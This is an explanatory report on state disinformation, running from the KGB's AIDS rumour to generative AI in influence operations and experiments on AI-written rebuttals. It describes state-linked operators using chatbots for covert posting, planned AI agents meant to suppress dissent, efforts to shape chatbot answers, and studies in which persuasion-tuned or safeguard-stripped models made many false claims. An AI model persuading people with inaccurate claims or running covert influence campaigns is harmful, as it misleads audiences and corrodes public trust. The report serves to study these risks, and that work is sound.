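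The rumour outlived the campaign by decades. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published a telephone survey of 500 Black Americans in 2005, eighteen years after the Soviet disavowal. Nearly half agreed that HIV was man-made, and over a quarter agreed that it came from a government laboratory. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the one about Fort Detrick. His government's delay in introducing effective drugs may have caused up to 300,000 additional deaths. Studies in both countries have linked such beliefs to riskier sex and to avoiding tests and treatment.

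It is uncertain how much of this the KGB caused, because similar theories existed before its campaign and had their own sources. Selvage and Nehring suggest using mentions of "Fort Detrick" to trace the KGB's influence, since the KGB popularised that detail. By that test, its version was still circulating in February 2018, when the French edition of the Russian state outlet Sputnik cited Segal's theory. But this method cannot show how many people believe the rumour because of the KGB.

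### Why Moscow stopped

The clearest result was a change in Soviet behaviour. Romerstein said the stories practically disappeared, as if someone had turned off a tap, but he was describing the official media, and covert work continued. The Stasi claimed to have helped finance a documentary featuring the Segals, though the film-makers deny any Stasi involvement. West German television showed the film three times in 1989, and Britain's Channel Four broadcast it in 1990. The Stasi was still encouraging its Bulgarian counterparts to promote it well after Gorbachev's promise.

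Schoen and Lamb argue that the group's exposure of the campaign helped convince Gorbachev that crude disinformation did him more harm than good. The timing supports them, since he complained about the group's report and the retraction followed within weeks. They admit he might have reached the same conclusion without the exposure, but say the group sped up his decision.

The rival explanation is that Gorbachev needed good relations with Washington. He was about to sign the December 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A CIA assessment from about that time found that Moscow was dissatisfied with its front organisations and was turning to public diplomacy and "dialogue" with the West. *Health disinformation & social media* (2020) gives a more specific motive, which is that the Soviet Union needed help from American virologists because AIDS had reached the country.

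In a cable of 27 August 1987, the US State Department told embassies that Soviet media were still making the charge but that one report had explicitly distanced itself from Segal. Moscow was therefore already backing away from its main witness two months before the angry meeting at which Gorbachev confronted Shultz. The cable does not show whether the group's July paper or Moscow's own needs caused this shift.

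The group's earlier record makes Gorbachev's needs the likelier explanation. It had been exposing Soviet disinformation since 1981, yet the number of Soviet forgeries it detected rose from 4 in 1980 to 12 in 1983, and the Soviets restarted the AIDS campaign after four years of publicity. Schoen and Lamb suggest that the group drove up Soviet spending on disinformation and so helped to bankrupt the country. This argument is weak because the rise in forgeries may reflect better detection, and higher spending would usually mean that the Soviet government thought disinformation was working.

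By 1987, Moscow had come to want something from Washington. Gorbachev's foreign policy probably explains why he was willing to make concessions. The group's evidence helps explain why he conceded on this particular story, because American officials could not have demanded a retraction of a campaign they could not prove.

### What the method needed

The group took almost a year to produce the 1987 report and spent much of that time arguing over what the agencies could declassify. It traced the rumour with the help of the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, whose monitors had followed the story from the *Patriot* to the Soviet press.

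It also depended on a few experts. David Hertzberg, a young State Department analyst, wrote almost all of the Foreign Affairs Notes. The last one appeared in January 1988, shortly after Bailey left, and Hertzberg moved to another post that spring.

Diplomatic leverage was the hardest requirement to maintain, because the diplomats who had it disliked using it against disinformation. According to one of Schoen and Lamb's sources, Shultz came home from Moscow annoyed at the trouble the report had caused and ordered his staff not to produce another. Congress gave the job to USIA instead. In September 1988, Wick and the head of the Soviet news agency Novosti agreed to meet regularly to settle complaints, and a fax line followed in November. This suited Moscow, which preferred to keep such disputes out of the newspapers.

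After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US government saw no need to keep rebutting disinformation and redirected the funding for USIA's two specialists, much as it has since closed their present-day equivalents. One of the two, Todd Leventhal, kept rebutting the AIDS story and others like it until he left government in 1996.

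## How are states using generative AI against hostile narratives?

The Active Measures Working Group dealt with one forgery or rumour at a time. Governments now face opponents who can generate a batch of posts with a single prompt, and several governments have begun to use, buy or announce AI tools of their own. Public evidence is much better for the hostile campaigns than for government responses, because AI companies publish reports on the accounts they ban, while governments say little about what their tools do.

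### What Russia, China and Iran do with AI

Rybar is a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar asked for seven tweets in one prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that an account's following mattered more than who or what had written the text. Six tweets are a small sample, but they came from the same prompt, which makes them easier to compare.

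The same report gives a rare inside view of a Chinese operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. In October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had little success, and none of its videos that OpenAI found had more than four views on YouTube.

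OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese operations. In one, operators who probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients posed as Americans, complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. Most posts in both operations got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the data-centre campaign. Many Americans also make the same complaint without China's help. The Reagan White House blurred a similar distinction between foreign influence and domestic opinion when it blamed foreign manipulation for the nuclear freeze movement.

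Other operations revive the Soviet methods of front organisations and planted stories. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT only to write posts advertising the site. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian-run research centre in Latin America that mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. The local people it hired apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). An Iranian network in the same OpenAI report invented seven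 Western journalists and used their names on nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

Anthropic has also found such work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, includes influence operations among seven kinds of harm. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, expects Iran to keep adding AI to its influence operations to make its stories more credible. But an AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI could not see the Chinese team's use of locally run models, and the most careful operators may never appear in these reports.

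### What governments have done in reply

A tool that officials have asked for may never go into service, so the table separates documented use from contracts, purchase requests and announcements.

| Government | What it did | Job | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Published software that finds copied, reworded and translated posts | Monitoring | Documented use |
| United Kingdom | Paid a company to look for disinformation on social media with AI | Monitoring | Documented use |
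| European Union | Proposed a centre for sharing work on foreign manipulation | Monitoring | Announcement |
| Ukraine | Introduced an AI-generated spokeswoman | Presenting official statements | Documented use |
| United States, State Department | Told embassies to use Community Notes and AI tools | Monitoring and rebuttal | Announcement, in a leaked order |
| United States, Special Operations Command | Sought AI agents for influence operations | Conversation and posting | Purchase request |
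| Israel | Reportedly paid for fake accounts that used ChatGPT | Covert posting | Documented use, though the ministry denied its role |
| Israel | Hired a firm to influence chatbots' answers | Supplying chatbots | Signed contract |
| Taiwan | Funded a Taiwanese language model | Supplying chatbots | Documented use |

France's monitoring is the easiest to examine because VIGINUM, its agency for detecting foreign digital interference, has published some of its software. The program, D3lta, turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. It then picks out the closest pairs and compares their language and spelling to sort them into copies, rewordings and translations. D3lta uses a language model to compare text but does not generate any. Supporters of a genuine campaign also repeat slogans, so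 analysts still have to find out who runs the accounts.

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, since renamed, bought monitoring from Logically, a company that combined AI with human analysts. The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 it announced a European Democracy Shield, which includes a centre where member states would pool their work on foreign manipulation.

In May 2024, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokeswoman who reads statements on consular matters. Using her saves filming time, and the ministry keeps control of the wording because people write the statements. Each video carries a code that links to the text on the ministry's website, so that viewers can tell it from a fake. Shi is closer to a newsreader than to a rebuttal service, but the videos are white propaganda in the Cold War sense, with the sponsor named and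 the use of AI disclosed.

### The American cable of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American embassies and consulates to campaign against foreign propaganda. *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (Klonick, 2026) lists his five goals as countering hostile messages, widening access to information, exposing adversaries' conduct, supporting friendly local voices and "telling America's story". Embassies were to recruit local influencers and community leaders to carry American-funded messages that would feel local, which is grey propaganda if the influencers do not name their sponsor.

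Reuters also saw the cable. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (Satter, 2026) reports that it recommended X's Community Notes feature and unspecified AI tools. The cable shows that the State Department wanted diplomats to use AI, but it does not show how they have used it.

Community Notes lets volunteers add corrections or context to posts, but a note becomes public only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. This rule gives some protection against partisan notes, but it works better for plain factual errors than for political disputes. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, points out that a hostile group can keep a note hidden by voting to make contributors appear divided. Uren's more serious objection is that notes check individual claims without identifying the campaign behind them. The Working Group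 got its strongest results by tracing forgeries to their source, which an embassy does not do by adding a note to a post.

Rubio also told embassies to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units. FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), a favourable assessment from a Washington think tank, cites a precedent from the 1990s, when such a unit supported the American embassy in Colombia against drug trafficking. FDD argues that inaction is harmful. In its view, Russian influence work helped create the conditions in which Niger ended its military agreement with Washington, which contributed to the loss of a $280 million base. But Niger had also had a coup. FDD itself warns that messages that seem manipulative could backfire on the United States.

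The State Department and the US military have worked against each other before. During Donald Trump's first presidency, military teams used fake accounts to spread doubts about China's COVID-19 vaccine, despite objections from State Department officials. According to Uren, this friction arises because military deception usually serves one operation in one place, whereas diplomats need foreign audiences to believe them for years.

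### Posting and arguing at scale

Seven months before the cable, *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) revealed that Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's special forces, was looking for AI to expand its influence operations. The list of technology it hoped to buy over the next five to seven years included a system of AI agents with "specialized roles". An agent is a program, usually built on an LLM, that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. In such a system, one agent might read posts, another draft replies, a third check the drafts and a fourth publish them.

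The command wrote that the information environment moves too fast for its personnel to engage audiences adequately online. It wanted to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time" and to "suppress dissenting arguments". The second aim goes well beyond answering propaganda. Dan Lessard, a spokesman, said that Pentagon rules require human oversight and decision-making for all such systems. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the need for speed, because having a person approve every reply would bring back the delay, while having a person approve only the general instructions would leave individual replies unchecked.

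One case of covert posting involves Israel. In May 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, had used to generate posts and comments for fake profiles, including some about the war in Gaza. The *New York Times* reported the following month that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign, but the ministry denied it.

Evidence is weakest for states using AI to converse with audiences. Special Operations Command sought to buy a system that would engage audiences in real time, but the request does not show that anyone has built one or that such exchanges would change minds.

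### Shaping what chatbots say

States can also try to influence the answers that commercial chatbots give. American law requires firms that lobby or campaign for foreign governments to register the work with the Justice Department, and in September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm, disclosed a $6 million contract to work for Israel. The firm agreed to produce videos and other material for young people, and to create websites and content that would affect how chatbots such as ChatGPT answer. The filing documents the plan and its funding, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots' answers changed.

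If the pages are accurate and name their sponsor, publishing them differs little from a government press office supplying a reference library. It becomes LLM grooming when a state publishes in bulk so that its version crowds out others.

Taiwan's government funded its own language model, TAIDE, which it began developing in 2023 and trained on Taiwanese material. It released a version in April 2024. Officials wanted an alternative to Chinese models, whose developers must follow Chinese censorship rules. Having its own model gives the state much more control over the answers than placing web pages does, but those answers reach only people who choose TAIDE over better-known chatbots.

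### What the United States closed

Rubio gave embassies this work after closing the office best placed to coordinate it. The Global Engagement Center had led the State Department's efforts against foreign propaganda until Congress withdrew its funding at the end of 2024. Rubio closed its smaller successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, in April 2025, saying that officials had used it to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Uren, who had dealt with the Global Engagement Center, thought the center had rightly concentrated on foreign interference. By October 2025 the department was reportedly considering reviving some of the work.

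The broadcasters also shrank. Until March 2025, Voice of America published and broadcast in 49 languages. Then President Trump ordered cuts to its parent, the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which put VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, and about 1,300 other employees on leave (Hoyt 2026, *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*). Trump had already fired six of the seven members of the bipartisan board whose approval the agency needed to remove a director.

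Judges have ruled against much of this. In March 2026, federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to undo its cuts. Democracy Now!'s *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump Admin Illegally Fired Head* (2026) reports that a ruling that year also voided the appointment of the agency's interim chief. The appeals court ruled unanimously for Abramowitz in November because the board had not approved the firing. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed briefs supporting the broadcasters, had argued that editorial independence is essential to their credibility.

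The rulings have not restored the service. VOA was operating in eight languages in October 2026, with no English broadcasts, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by Save VOA, a group campaigning for the station. VOA reopened its main English website that month after almost 19 months, mostly with translations of stories from the surviving services. The government then argued that parts of the lawsuits were moot because it had changed its policies, and filed a list of jobs to be filled, only 17 of them at VOA. The State Department's inspector general had found in September that the agency could not show it had sufficiently weighed the costs and benefits of its cuts. *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that, in the wider reorganisation of foreign affairs agencies, the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on leave for employees who had received layoff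 notices in 2025.

Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty fared better. In May 2025, when its federal money was arriving late and it had furloughed scores of employees, the EU promised it $6.2 million in emergency funding (Michigan Public, 2025). Congress later gave it $112.5 million for the 2026 financial year. In March 2026 it closed its Bulgarian, Romanian and North Macedonian services and a Pashto service for Pakistan's tribal areas. It also planned to merge its four units for audiences in Russia that May, and promised more money for tools to bypass censorship (RFE/RL, 2026). A 2023 survey put its weekly reach in Russia at 8.7 per cent of adults, not far below Radio Liberty's roughly 10 per cent in the mid-1980s.

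Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts to China and its neighbours, announced in October 2025 that it was closing its news operations. It resumed broadcasts to China after Congress gave the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) $653 million for 2026, more than four times the $153 million proposed for winding the agency down (The Independent, *Radio Free Asia resumes China broadcasts after Congress restores funding*).

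An LLM could translate bulletins into the 41 languages VOA has dropped, but many former listeners will have formed other habits since March 2025.

### Speaking to one's own public

American law treats foreign and domestic audiences differently. The Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to run information programmes abroad, including VOA. Congress did not want the government to use them on Americans, and amendments in 1972 and 1985 explicitly banned distributing the material at home. Since a reform took effect in July 2013, the State Department and the broadcasting agency may give Americans their material on request, but they may not spend the programmes' money to influence public opinion in the United States.

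The reform also lets the two agencies use any medium, even if Americans are likely to come across the message. An embassy can therefore post a rebuttal on X, where millions of Americans may read it, as long as it is addressing people abroad. Relying on the intended audience worked fairly well for broadcasts, because a station's language and the direction of its transmitter showed whom it was addressing. A system that replies to individuals has to determine whether each person is abroad, and many people hide their location or write in English from other countries.

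Smith–Mundt covers only those two agencies. The Pentagon has its own restrictions, which Lessard cited when he said that the command's operations do not target Americans. Biddle notes that the internet makes this hard to guarantee. Congress's spending laws more broadly prohibit unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, applies this rule to agencies that present their own material to Americans under someone else's name. An agency could break the rule by using a paid influencer or AI persona that hid its government sponsor from an American audience, even if everything the influencer or persona said was true.

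Other countries set different limits. A 2021 French decree restricts the agency VIGINUM to publicly accessible content and to campaigns with foreign involvement, and VIGINUM leaves replies to others. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in 2023 that government units had recorded criticism of pandemic policy by British politicians and academics. Software makes that mistake easier to repeat because it can collect far more domestic opinion than officials could read.

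Governments can also try to persuade platforms to remove posts, which in the United States raises free speech questions under the First Amendment. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court heard claims that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to suppress lawful speech. Six justices held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not traced their injuries to particular government messages. Klonick argues that this left the law on such pressure largely unresolved, and that the 2026 cable will revive the question because the government is now endorsing a platform whose owner has worked for it.

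## Can AI-written rebuttals change people's minds?

In 1986 Kathleen Bailey changed an African official's mind about the AIDS rumour by explaining where it came from and showing him what scientists had said. This required a well-informed diplomat and a personal meeting. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a language model can do the same for large numbers of people. Their participants were mostly American and British adults paid to take online surveys.

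### Arguing with believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran the best-known test, published in *Science* in September 2024 as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then tried to refute the theory in conversation with some of the participants, chosen at random, starting from the evidence each had given. The rest chatted with it about an unrelated subject. After three rounds, or about eight minutes, everyone rated the statement again.

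In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the rebuttal group than in the control group. In a second experiment, with slightly different wording, the difference was 12.3 points. Over a quarter of the rebuttal group in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved less, by about 6 points.

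In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, covering 2,044 believers. The corrected data still show a fall of about 20 per cent, so the main finding stands, although the detailed figures above come from the original version. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College. This independent support matters because most of the other follow-up work comes from members of the original team.

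The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment on 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with some of them, and their belief fell substantially compared with two control groups. Participants who initially viewed Jews unfavourably also came to view them more favourably.

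### Facts do most of the work

Several features of these conversations could explain the effect, such as the AI seeming neutral, polite or tireless. To find out which ones mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed or changed one feature at a time, then measured belief again straight after the conversation to see whether the effect shrank.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
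|---|---|
| **First experiment, 1,290 people** | |
| Standard rebuttal | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, 903 people** | |
| Standard rebuttal | 14.6 |
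| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the rebuttal. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false but relied on stories and appeals to empathy, and the rebuttal lost about two-thirds of its effect. The other differences in the first experiment are small enough to be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out modest effects because the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so.

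Whether people know they are talking to an AI seems to matter little. In a preregistered experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the rebuttals worked even when participants thought the AI was human.

A single message kept about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, and a government could deliver a message much more easily than an eight-minute chat. Unlike a leaflet, though, each message answered one person's own reasons for believing the theory, which the model had read beforehand. Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, and no human expert knows enough to answer all of it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be just as persuasive if they could supply comparable evidence.

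### Persuasion and accuracy

If facts persuade, a government might tune its AI to use more of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, examined this approach. It ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models set up to move their opinion in a given direction, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues from both left and right. On average, the AI moved opinion 9.4 points more than the control condition did.

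The researchers then compared ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different further training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
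| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a state or a campaign would not need the most advanced AI.

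The small benefit from personal information is surprising, given how well tailored rebuttals worked on conspiracy theories. This is probably because people reveal their reasons during a conversation anyway, so a model that starts without them can soon respond to them.

Most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it offer more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. For GPT-4.5, in one experiment, it fell from 70 to 56 per cent.

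The combined effect is clearest in the most persuasive set-up that the researchers could identify, compared with the average one.

| | Average version | Most persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation (calculated) | About 4.7 | About 15.5 |
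| Inaccurate claims per conversation (calculated) | About 0.9 | About 6.6 |

Someone who talked to the most persuasive version heard about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When researchers told a model to use made-up information in one test, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of volume, probably because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of well-supported ones and turns to weaker ones.

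A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that volume is the AI's main advantage. It compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But the debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

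The same study found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A government that uses AI to persuade cannot count on its audience to catch errors, at least during the conversation. Journalists and hostile states have more time to check. TASS embarrassed the Active Measures Working Group at a press conference over a few wrong facts, and an AI system could make several such errors in every conversation.

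### Does a truthful rebuttal have to be weaker?

Most of the issues in the British experiments were matters of opinion, such as tax or immigration policy, which facts alone can't settle. But a government rebutting a false story has the better evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much persuasiveness an AI loses in that situation by keeping to accurate claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either against the theory or for it. A separate AI checked the claims. Almost all the theories were false.

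| Model | Change in belief when AI argued against the theory | Change when AI argued for it | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

When the AI was not instructed to be accurate, it promoted false theories about as effectively as it refuted them. With that instruction, rebuttals were about 2 points less effective, a difference that could be chance, while promotion lost roughly two-thirds of its effect. A government with a true case therefore loses little persuasive effect by requiring its AI to be accurate.

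A hostile government has no reason to add the instruction. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But such refusals don't protect people from operators who run models on their own machines, as the Chinese team that tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi did.

These results support the rule Dennis Kux set for the Working Group in the 1980s, which was to stick to what the group could prove and leave political argument alone. An AI gives up little persuasiveness by staying accurate when it is correcting a falsehood. On contested policy, the methods that make an AI more persuasive also tend to make it less accurate, and the temptation to use them is greater.

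### Warning people in advance

All these experiments dealt with beliefs that people already held or were considering. Prebunking instead warns people about a false claim or manipulation technique before they encounter it, and the idea dates from the Cold War.

Twenty-one American prisoners of war refused to go home when the Korean War ended in 1953, and many Americans concluded that their captors had "brainwashed" them. The psychologist William McGuire suspected that people are easiest to persuade when nobody has ever challenged their beliefs. In the early 1960s he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on truisms that students had rarely heard anyone dispute, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. They defended some truisms with supporting arguments alone. For others, they presented weak arguments against the truism and then refuted them. When the students later read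 a stronger attack, the truisms defended by refutation held up better than those defended only with supporting arguments. McGuire called this inoculation, because a vaccine also prepares the body with a weakened dose.

In the army's 1945 experiment, by contrast, the two-sided programme had worked better mainly on men who disagreed at first or were better educated. McGuire's students already accepted the truisms, and the weak attack helped them resist a later one. But truisms are an easier case than political claims, which most people have heard attacked and have already taken sides on.

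In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested inoculation against such claims during the 2024 American presidential election. The first wave, from 24 October to 4 November, included 5,432 registered voters. Some received a warning written by GPT-4o about false rumours of non-citizens voting or of dead people on the voter rolls, and the others received neutral material. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content. The chatbot followed a script and drew on public information from CISA, the American government agency that helps protect elections. Everyone then read two real published articles that spread the rumours, and rated how far they agreed with them on a scale from 0 to 10.

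People who received the warning agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group did. After reading the articles, the control group agreed slightly more than before and the warned group slightly less, so the warning more than cancelled out the articles' effect. It also led to a 0.48-point drop in belief in rumours it had not covered. This suggests that it made people more sceptical of election rumours in general, as inoculation theory predicts. Trust that the national election would be counted accurately rose by 0.16 points.

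On a 100-point scale, the main effect would be about 3 points, much smaller than in the conspiracy experiments. This is partly because those experiments included only believers, whose belief had more room to fall, while many of the voters had never believed the rumours. Democrats started at about 2.5 out of 10 and Republicans at about 7.

The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot. That comparison is rough, because only 624 people read an article, but it agrees with the finding that a single message has most of the effect of a conversation. A government probably does not need a chatbot to warn its citizens about a forgery.

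### Rebutting foreign propaganda

Few experiments, if any, have tested AI-written rebuttals of Russian or Chinese state narratives on real people. Governments that buy systems to write such rebuttals are therefore relying mostly on experiments about domestic conspiracy theories, policy debates and election rumours.

The closest evidence comes from false stories that were only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who held a conspiratorial view of a recent event. The first, with 472 people, took place soon after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second, with 1,042, followed the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, talking to the AI lowered belief in the theory by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant conversation.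 It lowered belief by about 6 points compared with reading a list of known facts.

Almost nothing was known about the motives of the gunman who attacked Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more often urged people to wait for it. Its rebuttals still worked, though less well than rebuttals of older conspiracy theories. This matters for countering state propaganda, which often makes claims about new events before investigators have established much.

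Weakening the false story did not always increase trust in the official one. Trust in the official account of the Trump shooting did not rise measurably, perhaps because an official account barely existed. Trust in the official account of the Kirk murder rose by 5 points, but the list of facts raised it nearly as much.

Much foreign propaganda also contains no clear falsehood. The Chinese operation that posed as Americans worried about electricity bills linked to genuine news stories. An AI that works by supplying contrary facts would have little to correct there, and if it argued about whether data centres are worth the cost, it would again face the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Soviet propaganda also included both factual deception and contestable judgements. Western radio countered it well when Moscow hid the destruction of the Korean airliner, but badly on whether Solidarity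 was a threat.

The experiments above also tested only American and British adults reading English. They do not show how a Nigerian reader would respond to an American AI that contradicted a story in a local newspaper.

### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

All of these experiments were online surveys, and effects in the field are likely to be smaller, partly because opinions drift back. The studies that contacted people again found that the effects faded at very different rates.

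| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2024 | 16.8 points | No detectable loss | 2 months |
| British political opinions, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Varied by conversation | 36–42% of the effect remained | 1 month |
| British political opinions, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Election rumours, 2024 | 0.32 points out of 10 | 0.20 points | About a week |
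| Trust in the national election, 2024 | 0.16 points out of 10 | No clear effect | About a week |

Changes in conspiracy beliefs persisted far better than changes in political opinions. A plausible reason is that people who learn that a piece of evidence was false rarely hear anything that restores their belief in it, while they keep hearing arguments about tax and immigration. But the studies differed in other ways too, and the longest follow-up measured only opinions. After the election, Republicans, who had just won, became much more confident in the count, which swamped the warning's small effect on trust.

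Attention is the next difference. Participants in the 2026 debating study typically spent 14 minutes in each conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce without paying people. Costello and colleagues excluded 297 people from their first experiment because they had failed an attention check or never reached it. In the election study, the effects were stronger among people who engaged properly with the material, so skimming weakened the result even among paid participants. But when the 2024 conspiracy study was repeated with a supplier whose respondents are relatively inattentive, belief still fell by 11 points.

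*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 30- to 60-second campaign videos, using 5,267 participants and three American policy issues. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos. Outside a survey, a government will find it much easier to get someone to watch a short video, which demands less attention, than to get them to argue about politics with a chatbot.

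The people who agree to take part are also unusual because they signed up for surveys, and those who most distrust researchers or governments may never have seen the invitation. Participants also differ widely in how much they change their minds, which averages hide. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their opinion, while 40 changed it a lot early on and then drifted partly back.

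Finally, most experiments present only one side. In the study where an AI first promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief ended up lower than where it had started. This is encouraging for rebuttal, but it also shows how quickly another message can reverse a new opinion. Participants had also learned that the first AI had misled them, which is more help than a government's audience would get. Outside the laboratory, the hostile state can also use AI to answer the rebuttal.

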